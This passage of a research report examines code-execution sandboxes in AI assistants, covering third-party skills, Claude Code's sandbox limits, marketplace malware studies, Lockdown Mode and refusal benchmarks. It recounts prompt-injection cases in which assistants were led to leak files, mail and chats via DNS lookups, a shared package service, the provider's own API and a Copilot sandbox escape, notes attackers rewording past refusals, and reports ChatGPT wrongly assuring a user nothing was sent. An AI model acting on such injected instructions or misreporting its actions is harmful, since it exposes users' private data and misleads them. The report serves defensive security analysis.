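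OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on all plans. The standard date for Enterprise workspaces is December 11, 2026, but some workspaces, including some government ones, have until February 2027. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* recommends plugins as replacements. Outsiders will still be able to write instructions for OpenAI's tools but will package them differently.

### Outside scripts in the provider's sandbox

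A skill goes further than a custom GPT's instructions because it can include finished programs. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* uses the example of a skill for PDF files, a folder that contains a file of instructions called `SKILL.md`, a guide to filling in forms, and a script, `fill_form.py`. Claude loads it in stages:

1. At the start, Claude sees only the skill's name and description.
2. When a user asks for something that matches the description, Claude reads `SKILL.md`.
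3. If the task involves a form, Claude reads the form guide and runs the script.
4. The script's output enters Claude's context, but its code does not.

When Claude writes a program itself, the user can read it in the record of the conversation. Running a skill's script removes this safeguard, which is one of the main ones a code execution tool has. The record may show only a command with the script's name, and it's possible that neither the user nor Claude has read the code.

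Anthropic runs third-party skills in the same environment as its own skills. In the API, that environment has no network access, so a malicious script can't contact its author directly. It can still do harm inside the container, such as changing the account number on every invoice it fills in. In the Claude apps, a skill's network access depends on the user's or administrator's settings. In Claude Code, a skill can normally use the network like any other program on the user's computer. A company that has approved a skill for the API should therefore review it again before its programmers use it in Claude Code.

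### What the providers advise

Anthropic advises people to use only skills that they wrote or got from Anthropic, and to treat adding one like installing software. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* has an eight-step checklist for companies that want to use skills from other sources. Its steps include reading every file, running the scripts in a sandbox to see whether they match the description, and looking for instructions to hide actions from users. Reviewers should also consider tools in combination, because a skill that reads files and uses the network can do more harm than one that does either alone.

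OpenAI's *Skills* tells developers to treat skills as "privileged code and instructions" and to avoid letting consumers choose freely from an open catalog. Developers should inspect each skill, build it into a particular feature, and require approval before it does anything with serious consequences. This caution makes sense because OpenAI's API gives a skill's instructions the same priority as the user's other instructions, so a stranger's text can carry as much weight as the user's request.

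A review also becomes outdated when the skill changes. If a request to Anthropic's API doesn't specify a version, Claude uses the latest one, so a colleague who uploads a new version immediately changes what the company's live application runs. OpenAI's API uses a default version, which it tracks separately from the newest upload. Anthropic recommends specifying a fixed version in live applications and reviewing every update as if it were a new skill. But a fixed version doesn't help much if the skill downloads other software or instructions each time it runs.

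Few individuals will work through an eight-step checklist. Anthropic offers automatic scanning of skills and plugins, but only on Enterprise plans. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, a scan ends in a pass, a warning or a failure, and a failure blocks the skill unless someone with the right permission allows it. Scanning is on by default for organizations that hadn't chosen a setting before October 2, 2026.

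Anthropic doesn't scan skills that were already in the organization, skills uploaded through the API, or MCP servers. It also doesn't scan any skills for organizations with zero data retention, health privacy arrangements or their own encryption keys. A hospital may therefore have stricter data terms than an ordinary company but have to check its skills without Anthropic's scan.

### Risky skills in public collections

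*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurement. The researchers examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August. A Claude model read each skill's files, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 used nearly all of the skills in a sandbox, and in most cases a Gemini model assessed what happened. The researchers judged 206 skills malicious and 132 suspicious, together 5.4 percent of the total.

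Other studies give very different figures, mainly because they count different things. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns. They then ran the 4,287 that matched, using fake passwords and keys as bait, and reviewed by hand those that misbehaved. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) started with skills that scanners had flagged and checked whether each fit the GitHub project containing it.

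| Study | What was counted | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pandey and colleagues | Skills that models judged malicious or suspicious | 5.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Skills with confirmed malicious behavior | 0.16 |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Skills flagged by ClawHub's scanners | 46.8 |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Flagged cases still suspicious after the project check | 0.52 |

The 46.8 percent figure is almost certainly far too high as an estimate of malice. The project check removed all but 15 of 2,887 flagged cases, though it may have cleared too many, because an attacker can build a convincing project around a harmful skill. Liu and colleagues' figure is a minimum because they never ran the skills their first search missed.

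The 5.4 percent figure also needs careful interpretation. Roughly a third of the skills with signs of a threat were openly offensive security tools, which a professional tester might want. Pandey and colleagues hadn't finished checking the flagged skills by hand, so they don't report how many were false alarms. They read 140 randomly chosen skills from the benign group in full and found no missed threats. If 2.1 percent of that group were threats, a sample of 140 would contain none about 5 percent of the time. A higher rate is therefore unlikely, but 2.1 percent of the 5,971 benign skills would still be about 125 missed threats.

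Non-malicious skills may be the larger problem. Half of the skills showed evidence that they could run shell commands, and 13 percent that they could read credentials. About 10 percent combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An injected instruction could exploit that combination even if the skill's author meant no harm. Of the 1,621 skills with the most serious exposure, about four in five had a benign verdict, so a scanner that checks only for malicious skills would let them through. Anthropic acknowledges that its own scanning won't catch a skill that misbehaves without being malicious.

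Skill authors rarely disclose these capabilities. Only 12.7 percent of the skills with readable headers listed any tools, and 59 percent of those lists left out something the skill could do. The list names tools that the skill may use without asking but doesn't restrict it to them, and at least one major agent still lets the skill call unlisted tools.

Popular skills still need review. Pandey and colleagues found no consistent link between a skill's popularity and whether it was malicious, and more popular skills were somewhat more likely to carry serious exposure. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an early 2026 campaign on ClawHub in which attackers faked popularity by inflating download counts and ratings. By February 5, investigators had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Publishing a skill required only a `SKILL.md`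 file and an account more than a week old.

Control of a skill can also pass to someone else. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an attacker could have taken over, affecting 121 skills. The marketplaces removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported.

These studies cover public collections, so they can't establish how safe OpenAI's and Anthropic's own skills are. They also don't measure how much harm the same skills would do in a hosted sandbox. The ClawHub campaign stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys from Macs and Windows PCs. A new hosted container has none of these unless someone puts them there, which is a strong reason to run an unfamiliar skill in one.

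### Provider tools on the user's computer

With local execution, the provider writes the tool but the user or developer supplies the computer. OpenAI's shell tool can run commands either in OpenAI's container or on a developer's machine. The model issues the same kind of command in both cases, but a developer who runs the commands locally has to build the sandbox.

Claude Code comes with a sandbox for local use, but it covers only part of the program. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. The programmer has installed another company's MCP server to query a database and has set up a hook, a script that runs automatically at certain moments, to tidy each file after Claude edits it. Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code explains what the built-in sandbox does with each part:

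- **Shell commands**, such as one that runs the project's tests, run inside the sandbox.
- **The MCP server and the hook** run directly on the computer, outside it.
- **Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files** also run outside it, though Claude Code's permission rules still apply to them.

The sandbox limits how commands change files and use the network. By default, a command can still read almost anything on the computer that the programmer hasn't blocked, according to a May 2026 edition of Anthropic's sandbox guide. The sandbox doesn't limit the MCP server, so a dishonest developer could make it send the database to any server that the programmer's computer can reach.

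The same edition describes two ways shell commands can run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands anyway. If a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, Claude can ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both behaviors, and a company that relies on the sandbox should do so.

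Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. The programmer can run all of Claude Code, along with the MCP server and the hook, inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which is still in beta. A session that can edit Claude Code's settings could still add a hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time the program starts. Anthropic tells users of the runtime to block changes to the settings files.

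Data can also leave the computer when code runs locally. Claude Code sends the user's prompts and the files Claude reads to Anthropic, or to another provider the user has chosen, even when sandboxing is on.

Claude Code can also run in the cloud, where Anthropic manages the virtual machine, limits its network access with a proxy and keeps the programmer's GitHub token outside the sandbox. If the customer's organization sends cloud sessions to its own servers instead, the organization becomes responsible for those protections, so a user can't tell from the name "Claude Code" who operates the environment.

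### Checking the parts of a session

A hosted program can also act outside its sandbox by calling a developer's tools, as in Anthropic's expense-budget example. The container has no internet access, but the developer's application may contact another company to handle a call. If the developer lets scripts call a tool that sends email, a malicious script can send email even though its container is offline.

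The table applies the same three questions to this arrangement and the others.

| Case | Who operates the environment | Who supplied instructions or code | Where data can go, besides the model's provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Custom GPT with Code Interpreter | OpenAI | The builder and the model | Services the builder connected |
| Outside skill in Anthropic's API | Anthropic | The skill's author | Tools the developer connected |
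| Sandboxed command in Claude Code | The user | Usually the model | Approved domains |
| Local MCP server in Claude Code | The user | An outside developer | Anywhere the computer can reach |
| Hosted script that calls a developer's tool | Anthropic for the script, the developer for the tool | The model and the developer | The developer and services the tool contacts |

In each of these cases, "first-party" describes only part of the session, such as OpenAI's container or Anthropic's shell tool. A user who trusts the whole conversation on that basis is also trusting a GPT's builder or an MCP server's developer. The label comes closest to covering a whole session when a model writes its own code to analyze a spreadsheet in an offline container, with no skills or outside tools, though the spreadsheet may still contain someone else's instructions.

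Rehberger's finding complicates the claim, because labeling each component correctly would not have revealed the flaw. A user could have known that OpenAI ran the container and that a stranger had written the GPT without knowing that the GPT could open files from other chats. Users also need to know what the components share, including files, context and credentials.

That is hard to work out when one installation adds several components. According to OpenAI's whitepaper on app security, a plugin can include settings for MCP servers and hooks as well as apps and skills. OpenAI advises organizations to check which commands the servers and hooks start, which credentials they need, which network destinations they contact and when the hooks run, none of which can be learned from the publisher's name alone.

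## Whether a provider's sandbox keeps a user's data private

The simplest session with a first-party tool involves no outside skills, plugins or custom GPTs. A patient uploads a PDF of blood-test results to ChatGPT, the model writes some Python to read it, and the code runs in a container on OpenAI's servers. Many people would assume that nobody outside OpenAI can see the results. The reasoning behind that assumption goes roughly like this:

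1. Code in the sandbox can't reach the internet.
2. The provider keeps each account's containers apart from everyone else's.
3. The tool acts only for the person using it.
4. If the provider does open the network, it approves only safe destinations.
5. If a program tried to send the results to a stranger, the model would notice and say so.

Security researchers have published at least one counterexample to each premise of the argument that the data stay with the provider. Each premise probably still holds in the great majority of sessions.

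A single false assumption doesn't always cause a leak. To steal a user's data, an attacker needs both a route out of the sandbox and an instruction that makes the model send the data through it.

### "Code in the sandbox can't reach the internet"

OpenAI designed ChatGPT's Python environment to block outgoing connections. Researchers at the security vendor Check Point tried to open one from inside the container and failed, but the container could still look up domain names.

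Before a computer contacts a site such as `example.com`, it looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Other servers forward the lookup, which can reach a server run by the site's owner. The lookup can therefore carry a little information to the owner, even if the computer never connects to the site. OpenAI had blocked the connections but left the lookups working.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a demonstration with a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for an interpretation. ChatGPT gave an ordinary-looking medical assessment, while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. ChatGPT normally shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval before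 a GPT's action sends data to an outside service, but it did not ask for approval in this demonstration.

Even without a custom GPT, a single prompt pasted into an ordinary chat could expose every later message in that chat and text from uploaded files. Check Point suggests that an attacker could advertise such a prompt as a productivity tip or a trick for unlocking paid features. People expect a trick like that to contain strange text, so they might not question the prompt.

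A route out of a sandbox that carries very little data at a time, such as name lookups, is more dangerous when a language model chooses what to send, because an attacker can have the model pick out and condense the valuable parts first. A scanned laboratory report might take up 3 MB, while the patient's name and a three-sentence assessment fit in about 300 characters, or one ten-thousandth of the space. The assessment may also be worth more to a thief than the raw figures.

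The researchers could use this route to send commands to the container and collect the results. Neither appeared in the conversation, so ChatGPT's usual checks on its output didn't apply. They controlled only the container and don't claim to have broken into the machine that hosted it.

OpenAI finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published its findings. OpenAI said it had already identified the underlying problem on its own. This is a good sign about its internal testing, but it doesn't show how long the gap had been open or whether anyone else had found it. "No internet access" may mean only that programs can't open ordinary connections, so a company that asks a provider whether a sandbox is offline should ask specifically about name lookups.

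### "Each account's containers are separate"

In January 2026, Willison found that ChatGPT's programs installed packages through OpenAI's internal servers. Eight months later, Check Point found a way for an attacker to use one of those servers to collect stolen data, which had not seemed possible in January.

In *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (Check Point Research, September 8, 2026), Alexey Bukhteyev found that containers from different accounts couldn't contact one another but all used the same package service. The containers could download packages from this service and also attach text to items stored there. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, one account's container could read text that another account's container had written moments earlier.

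This flaw didn't let one customer browse another's files. The victim's own session had to pick up the attacker's command and hand over the data. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to plant the first instruction:

- The victim pastes a malicious prompt into a chat.
- The victim opens a shared conversation that contains the instruction and sends a message in it.
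- The victim uses a custom GPT whose configuration contains the instruction.

In Check Point's demonstration, the victim had connected Gmail to ChatGPT and then asked an unrelated question. ChatGPT answered normally, but in the same turn it also collected the attacker's command, retrieved email data and left it where the attacker's account could read it.

How much an attacker could take depended on what the session could access. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) lists Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, uploaded files and chat history as possible sources besides Gmail. Each app a user connected therefore increased the possible damage, even though the flaw was in OpenAI's package service, not in the apps.

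OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the package service, and the route no longer worked when Check Point published. The shutdown doesn't establish whether containers can write to anything else that other accounts can read. It might also explain why ordinary ChatGPT chats couldn't install packages in late August, though that is a guess.

OpenAI had made a similar mistake before, when all of one person's custom GPTs shared a container until May 2024. In both cases OpenAI had put the obvious isolation in place, and the weakness was in a shared resource that users couldn't see.

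### "The tool serves only its user"

The best-documented early counterexample is from 2023, when Avram Piltch, the editor-in-chief of Tom's Hardware, reproduced an attack that Rehberger had reported on Twitter. *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole* describes the test. Piltch uploaded a file with a fake password and a fake API key to ChatGPT, then pasted in the address of a web page he had written. The page contained a weather forecast and instructions to send the uploaded files to his server. ChatGPT summarized the forecast and followed the instructions, sending the fake password to his server.

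The attack worked often but not always. In some sessions ChatGPT wouldn't open the page, and in others it replied that it wasn't allowed to transmit file data that way. Sometimes it produced a link that would send the data only if Piltch clicked it. The attack also worked on a spreadsheet uploaded for analysis.

The offline sandbox did not protect the user's data here, because ChatGPT could open web addresses with a feature outside the sandbox. OpenAI has since restricted that route. Check Point's March report describes a web search tool that doesn't let sensitive chat content out through specially built addresses. Willison's January test of the download tool had a similar result.

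Piltch acknowledged that the victim had to paste in a link to a page containing malicious instructions. This is plausible because a stranger can post such instructions in a comment on a respectable page. Later attacks required even less action from the victim. In September 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, which needed only a malicious email in the victim's inbox. When ChatGPT's Deep Research agent went through the inbox, it followed the email's instructions and sent private information to an outside server, according to eSecurity Planet.

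The most serious case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. It writes and runs Python to analyze spreadsheets, draw charts and create PDFs. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, describes an attack developed at Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data-security company. It goes as follows:

1. A user asks Copilot about a document that contains hidden instructions.
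2. The instructions lead Copilot to start its code execution tool.
3. The attacker's code breaks out of the offline container and onto the machine that hosts it.
4. The attacker gets a live connection to the user's Copilot session, and can type prompts and read the complete answers.

With such a connection, an attacker can base each question on the answers to earlier ones. For example, the attacker might first ask which contracts the victim is negotiating, then ask for the lowest price the victim's company would accept. Microsoft's security update guide lists the flaw as CVE-2026-32193, and its severity score is 8.8 out of 10.

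Lahav calls this kind of attack "remote prompt execution" and presents ChatMate as the first public example. That claim is fairly narrow, because Reprompt, an earlier attack on Copilot from the security company Varonis, also sent follow-up instructions that depended on previous answers. Lahav acknowledges that the two are closely related. But Reprompt used internet features that Microsoft had meant Copilot to have, while ChatMate broke through the isolation. That is a worse failure for anyone who chose a hosted tool because of its isolation. It is also worse than either ChatGPT container flaw, since in those cases the code stayed in its container and used a service that OpenAI had left accessible.

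Providers can fix a flaw in a container, but they have no comparable fix for prompt injection, in which a model follows the wrong person's instructions. In a statement quoted by eSecurity Planet, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved". If that is right, providers have to assume that some injected instructions will succeed, so controlling how data can leave the sandbox becomes more important.

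### "Approved destinations are safe"

An allowlist can include a site where an attacker has an account, as the GitHub example showed. In October 2025, Rehberger found a case where the approved site was the provider's own.

Anthropic gave Claude's sandbox limited network access. Underhill (2025) reported in *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* that the default setting, "Package managers only", allowed a short list of domains that included Anthropic's own API. Although Anthropic already has the user's data, access to its API can expose that data to other people, because anyone can open an API account and store files in it. Rehberger explained in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, how hidden instructions could make Claude upload a victim's data to the attacker's account.

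SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reported that the attack worked only if Claude had network access, which was on by default for certain plans. This route could carry much more data than name lookups. SC Media quotes Rehberger's figure of up to 30 MB per upload, or about five million words of plain text, and multiple uploads were possible. The attack could also reach past conversations through Claude's memory feature.

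Anthropic at first dismissed Rehberger's report but later accepted it as a reportable vulnerability, according to OODA Loop's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. Anthropic urged users to monitor Claude or disable its network access, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. Disabling network access blocks this way of stealing data, but it also stops Claude from downloading packages. Monitoring is a much weaker protection because a short program may finish before the user can stop it.

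In January, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that PromptArmor had used the same approved domain to get another product, Cowork, to upload files to an attacker's account. Anthropic evidently hadn't closed the route everywhere after the October report. Cowork runs on the user's own computer, so it may have access to more files than someone would upload to a chat.

Anthropic is unusually well placed to close this gap because it runs both the sandbox and the service that receives the upload. It could reject any upload to an account that doesn't belong to the user. Without this check, a provider's own domain is as risky as any other site that accepts uploads from anyone.

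This case also shows that the argument's conclusion is too weak, because data can stay with the provider and still reach an attacker. When Claude uploaded a file to the attacker's account, the file was still on Anthropic's servers. In the September ChatGPT case, the stolen email stayed in OpenAI's package service until the attacker's ChatGPT account read it. Users need their data to stay within their own accounts, which is a stricter requirement.

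Such leaks are also hard for a company to detect. In a post on the September flaw, Security Arsenal notes that the traffic goes to OpenAI's own domains, which nearly every company allows.

### "The model would notice and say so"

In the personal-doctor demonstration, the researchers' server had already received the patient's name and medical assessment when the user asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the uploaded data anywhere. ChatGPT confidently answered that it hadn't, and said the file was only in a secure internal location.

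According to Check Point, the model assumed that the sandbox couldn't send data out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer it should resist or mention. On this account, ChatGPT was describing how the tool was supposed to work, not covering anything up. It had no network log to consult, and its answer would have been the same whether or not the data had leaked, so the user couldn't tell from the answer whether a leak had occurred.

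The September attack left one visible trace, a label that read "Talked to Gmail". A careful user might have wondered why an unrelated question involved Gmail. But Divya notes that the label appeared only after the access, when the user could no longer block it.

Models sometimes catch an attack. ChatGPT declined in some of Piltch's sessions. Claude blocked Rehberger's attack until he mixed harmless code into it. Copilot refused to run openly suspicious commands, and in rare cases it examined a disguised program and then declined to run it. In each case the attacker got through by trying again or changing the wording.

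A model that stops only some attempts to steal data still offers some protection, because an attacker who needs ten attempts is more likely to get caught than one who needs a single attempt. It helps less against an attacker who can send the same document to thousands of people. If a model stopped 95 percent of attempts and 2,000 people asked it about the document, 100 of them would still have data stolen.

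### What users can do

The easiest precaution is to limit the data the model can reach. Someone who never uses ChatGPT with Gmail can disconnect it, and the September attack would then have had no mailbox to read. eSecurity Planet also recommends the "Always ask" setting, which requires the user's approval before a connected app acts, so an unexpected request to open Gmail could alert them to an attack. But the setting covers only connected apps, so it wouldn't protect an uploaded file or the conversation itself.

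Prompts, shared chats and custom GPTs from strangers deserve the same caution as email attachments from strangers. That caution would have stopped both container attacks on ChatGPT. It helps less against the Copilot attack, because much of an office assistant's purpose is to read documents that other people wrote.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's most substantial defense is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that removes many of the routes by which data could leave but does not block injected instructions. OpenAI announced it on February 13 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) for organizations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and began extending it to personal and smaller business accounts on June 4.

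OpenAI describes the restrictions as deterministic. Ordinary software turns the features off, so the model can't use them even if an attacker persuades it to try. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the current restrictions.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
| --- | --- |
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images in ordinary replies | May not appear, and ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web |
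| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code in Canvas | Users can't approve network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off |
| Analysis of files the user uploads | Still available |
| Memory, conversation sharing and image generation | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

When ChatGPT reads a copy of a web page that OpenAI saved earlier, as it does in this mode, the site's owner receives no request that could carry private data. OpenAI also restricts fetching images from the web, because that would send such a request.

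In Lockdown Mode, the patient in the opening example could still have ChatGPT analyze the blood tests, because code execution on uploaded files stays on. That makes the mode practical, but the user still depends on the sandbox having no hidden way for data to leave. OpenAI's list doesn't mention name lookups or internal package services, so it isn't clear that Lockdown Mode would have blocked either of the routes Check Point found. It would probably have protected the mailbox in the September demonstration if the victim had a personal account, because on those accounts it blocks live access to outside services when that access conflicts with its protections.

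In workspaces that an organization manages, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app. Administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI recommends against any use of untrusted apps, and against letting a trusted app write anything that an attacker might be able to see. For example, a comment on a public GitHub page could reveal a password, while a note in a document that only two colleagues can open carries less risk. Reading data through a trusted app is less likely to leak it, but can supply secrets that then leak by another route.

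Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, but doing so to load one live web page during a sensitive task removes the protection from everything else in that chat. Loading the page in a separate chat is safer.

OpenAI says most people don't need Lockdown Mode, which it designed for users such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations. That seems right for someone asking about recipes, but the description may discourage some people who would benefit. For example, a person who uploads medical results twice a year gives up very little by turning it on for those sessions.

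OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents every leak. It warns that data may still get out through apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques.

In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for certain network features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser. In Codex, for example, the label and an explanation of the risks appear on the screen where a developer turns on internet access. The labels inform users but don't restrict anything. OpenAI plans to remove each label when it decides its safeguards have made the feature safe enough for general use.

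### Leaks from outside the sandbox

Check Point also found a way around Lockdown Mode, The Hacker News reported in November in *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The weakness was in HTML previews, which run web code from a reply as a small working page inside ChatGPT. A preview has its own sandbox within the app, separate from the container that runs Python. OpenAI's restrictions stopped a preview from contacting outside sites without the user's consent, but a pop-up window could escape those restrictions.

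An attacker could exploit the flaw through a crafted prompt, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat. The attacker could then steal chat messages or display a convincing fake update that installed malware. In the desktop app, the attacker could steal messages without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026.

A different flaw in the same feature was more damaging. Goyal (2026) reported in *Do the Math* that opening a shared ChatGPT link could let an attacker read the victim's private chats and act through the victim's account. OpenAI rated the report P1, a high priority, fixed the flaw on October 26, and paid a $5,000 reward. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) considered the reward a bit low for such a serious flaw.

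Lockdown Mode reliably turns off the features on OpenAI's list, but the bypass shows that an attacker can look for a feature OpenAI didn't recognize as a way to send data out. Neither preview flaw required a weakness in the Python container, so even a perfectly secure container wouldn't have protected these chats.

Data can also leave a chat service without any attack. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, examined the websites of 42 chatbot platforms, including some for health, legal and educational questions. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, the scripts that companies use for advertising and analytics. Nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many also sent users' email addresses, which can link a conversation to a named person. Even a title such as "Questions about my hepatitis test" can reveal private health information.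 The study covers web pages, not code execution, but a user's privacy depends on both.

### Demonstrations, abuse and the finders' interests

Researchers and journalists staged all the sandbox, file and preview leaks described here, and identified no real victims in their accounts. According to Security Arsenal, nobody had reported real-world abuse of the September package-service flaw at the time of publication.

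This is only partly reassuring, because a victim of either container attack on ChatGPT would have received a normal answer and had little or nothing to report. OpenAI is best placed to look for past abuse, since it operated the containers and the package service. But an attacker would have had to find the flaw before OpenAI fixed it and then get a prompt, chat or GPT to a victim worth attacking, which for most criminals is probably still harder than sending an ordinary phishing email.

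The published cases also can't be used to estimate how often sandboxes fail, because researchers who try to break into one and fail usually have nothing to publish. ChatGPT may be prominent in the list partly because so many people are trying to break it.

Several of the companies that reported these findings, including Check Point, Rubrik, Radware, Varonis and PromptArmor, are in the security business and have a commercial interest in the results. Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* cites the company's March finding and concludes that AI "requires an independent security layer on top", which suits a company that sells security products. Names such as "coerced insider", Check Point's term for an assistant that an attacker has persuaded to misuse its access, are also useful for marketing.

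The findings look solid. OpenAI acknowledged the name-lookup problem and retired the package service, Microsoft's security guide lists the Copilot flaw, and Anthropic eventually accepted Rehberger's report. Piltch, who had no security product to sell, reproduced the 2023 attack.

Check Point's recommendation is less convincing than its research. A security product on a customer's network can't monitor activity inside OpenAI's containers, and in the September case the data moved between two of them by a route that only OpenAI could close. Such a product might have detected ChatGPT reading the victim's Gmail, but an employee who has connected Gmail to ChatGPT expects it to do that.

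## Whether models refuse to run harmful code

All the container attacks described above needed the model's cooperation, so refusal can serve as a second layer of defense when the sandbox has a flaw.

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) recommends this layered approach. It puts a hardened sandbox first because nobody can guarantee that a model will never write malicious code. It still treats refusal as worthwhile, partly because some abuse, such as sending phishing emails from a program with network access, doesn't require escaping the sandbox. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) adds that refusals slow attackers down and can alert a security team to an attack in progress.

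### When refusing is the right response

A model should decline when a user asks for a program that attacks the machine running it. But harmful code can also reach the sandbox when the user has done nothing wrong, and a flat refusal is a poor answer in that case.

Suppose an accountant asks for the total of a folder of invoices, and one invoice contains a hidden instruction to delete the others. The model should ignore the instruction, add up the invoices and tell the accountant what it found. If a student asks for a simulation that would take three days, the model can suggest a smaller version, or start the program and let the sandbox's time limit stop it.

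A benchmark that reports a single refusal rate may therefore count a helpful answer as a failure.

### Two tests from 2024

Bhatt and colleagues wrote 500 prompts asking a model to misuse an attached code interpreter, with 100 in each of five categories:

- Escaping from the container.
- Gaining higher privileges inside it.
- Using it to attack other systems.
- Keeping a malicious process alive after a restart or logout.
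- Deceiving people, for example through phishing.

The prompts went to models from Meta's Llama and Code Llama families and OpenAI's GPT family. A separate judge model read each answer and decided whether it complied. On average, the models complied with 35 percent of the requests, with individual models ranging from 13 to 47 percent.

The researchers deliberately ran none of the code, which made the test safer, cheaper and easier to repeat. The 35 percent figure therefore measures willingness to write an attack. A model could count as complying even if its escape attempt had no chance of working.

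Three months later, Wan and colleagues tested newer models on the same set of prompts. Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest model, complied with 1 percent and GPT-4 Turbo with 0.8 percent. If they used all 500 prompts, the two models differed by one prompt. Adding Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters requests and answers, reduced Llama 3 405B's compliance rate to zero.

The drop from 35 percent doesn't reliably measure progress, because the two studies tested different models. The prompts were also single attempts, with no rewording after a refusal, and Wan and colleagues expected real attackers to find phrasings that got past both the model and the filter. Both results are now mainly of historical interest.

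### CIRCLE and the providers' own tools

CIRCLE, a July 2025 benchmark by Chua, tested the code interpreters that OpenAI and Google host with 1,260 prompts, all meant to exhaust the sandbox's resources. Sixty prompts ask for this directly. The other 1,200 are made from 60 requests for heavy work that sounds routine, each presented with 20 different cover stories, such as tuning a test system. GPT-4.1 sorted the results into six outcomes.

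The table combines asking a question and offering a safer alternative into one outcome. It omits responses with faulty or oversimplified code, so the rows don't add up to 100.

| Model | Refused (%) | Asked or offered an alternative (%) | Did the task (%) | Ran out of time (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0 | 26.9 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6 | 39.2 | 38.2 | 14.8 |
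| GPT-4.1 | 0.5 | 20.2 | 43.7 | 17.0 |
| o4-mini | 7.1 | 2.0 | 70.2 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0 | 13.4 | 20.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8 | 2.1 | 19.8 | 65.1 |

The o4-mini model had the highest refusal rate but also completed the most tasks, so refusal rates alone are not enough to judge a model's caution. GPT-4.1 Mini rarely refused, but it held back in about 41 percent of cases if asking questions and offering alternatives also count as caution. In a real conversation, a user could answer the question and the model might then go ahead.

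Chua concludes that cover stories substantially weaken the models' defenses. The refusal rates don't consistently support this, since o4-mini refused 7.4 percent of the disguised requests and none of the direct ones. One reason may be that the direct requests aren't obviously malicious. The published example amounts to repeating a pointless conversion for a minute or two, which a programmer might well do to test a machine's speed.

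The low refusal rates are less alarming than they look. Chua kept the prompts within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, including 1 to 2 GB of memory, to avoid causing real harm. Running such a program costs the provider little, and OpenAI charged about three cents per session at the time. The many Gemini timeouts are partly due to Google's 30-second limit, and in those cases the sandbox worked as intended. A firm limit is a better defense against resource exhaustion than a refusal because it works whatever the user's motive and doesn't require the model to guess how long a program will run.

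### CIBER and what happened in the container

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tested more serious kinds of harm, such as deleting files, reading sensitive ones and weakening a system's settings. It used 25 risky scenarios from an earlier collection and ran 57,000 tests in a Docker container that the researchers controlled. After each test, software compared the container's files with their earlier versions, looked for altered settings and listed the running processes. If it found the harmful change, the attack counted as a success, whatever the model had said.

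The researchers used two open-source frameworks. Open Interpreter gives a model direct access to the system and relies on the model to refuse to run harmful code. OpenCodeInterpreter scans programs for forbidden commands and runs the programs in its own sandbox. The researchers tested it with three small models that its developers had trained for it. The table gives the results for instructions in ordinary language.

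| Framework | Model | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Attacks rejected (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
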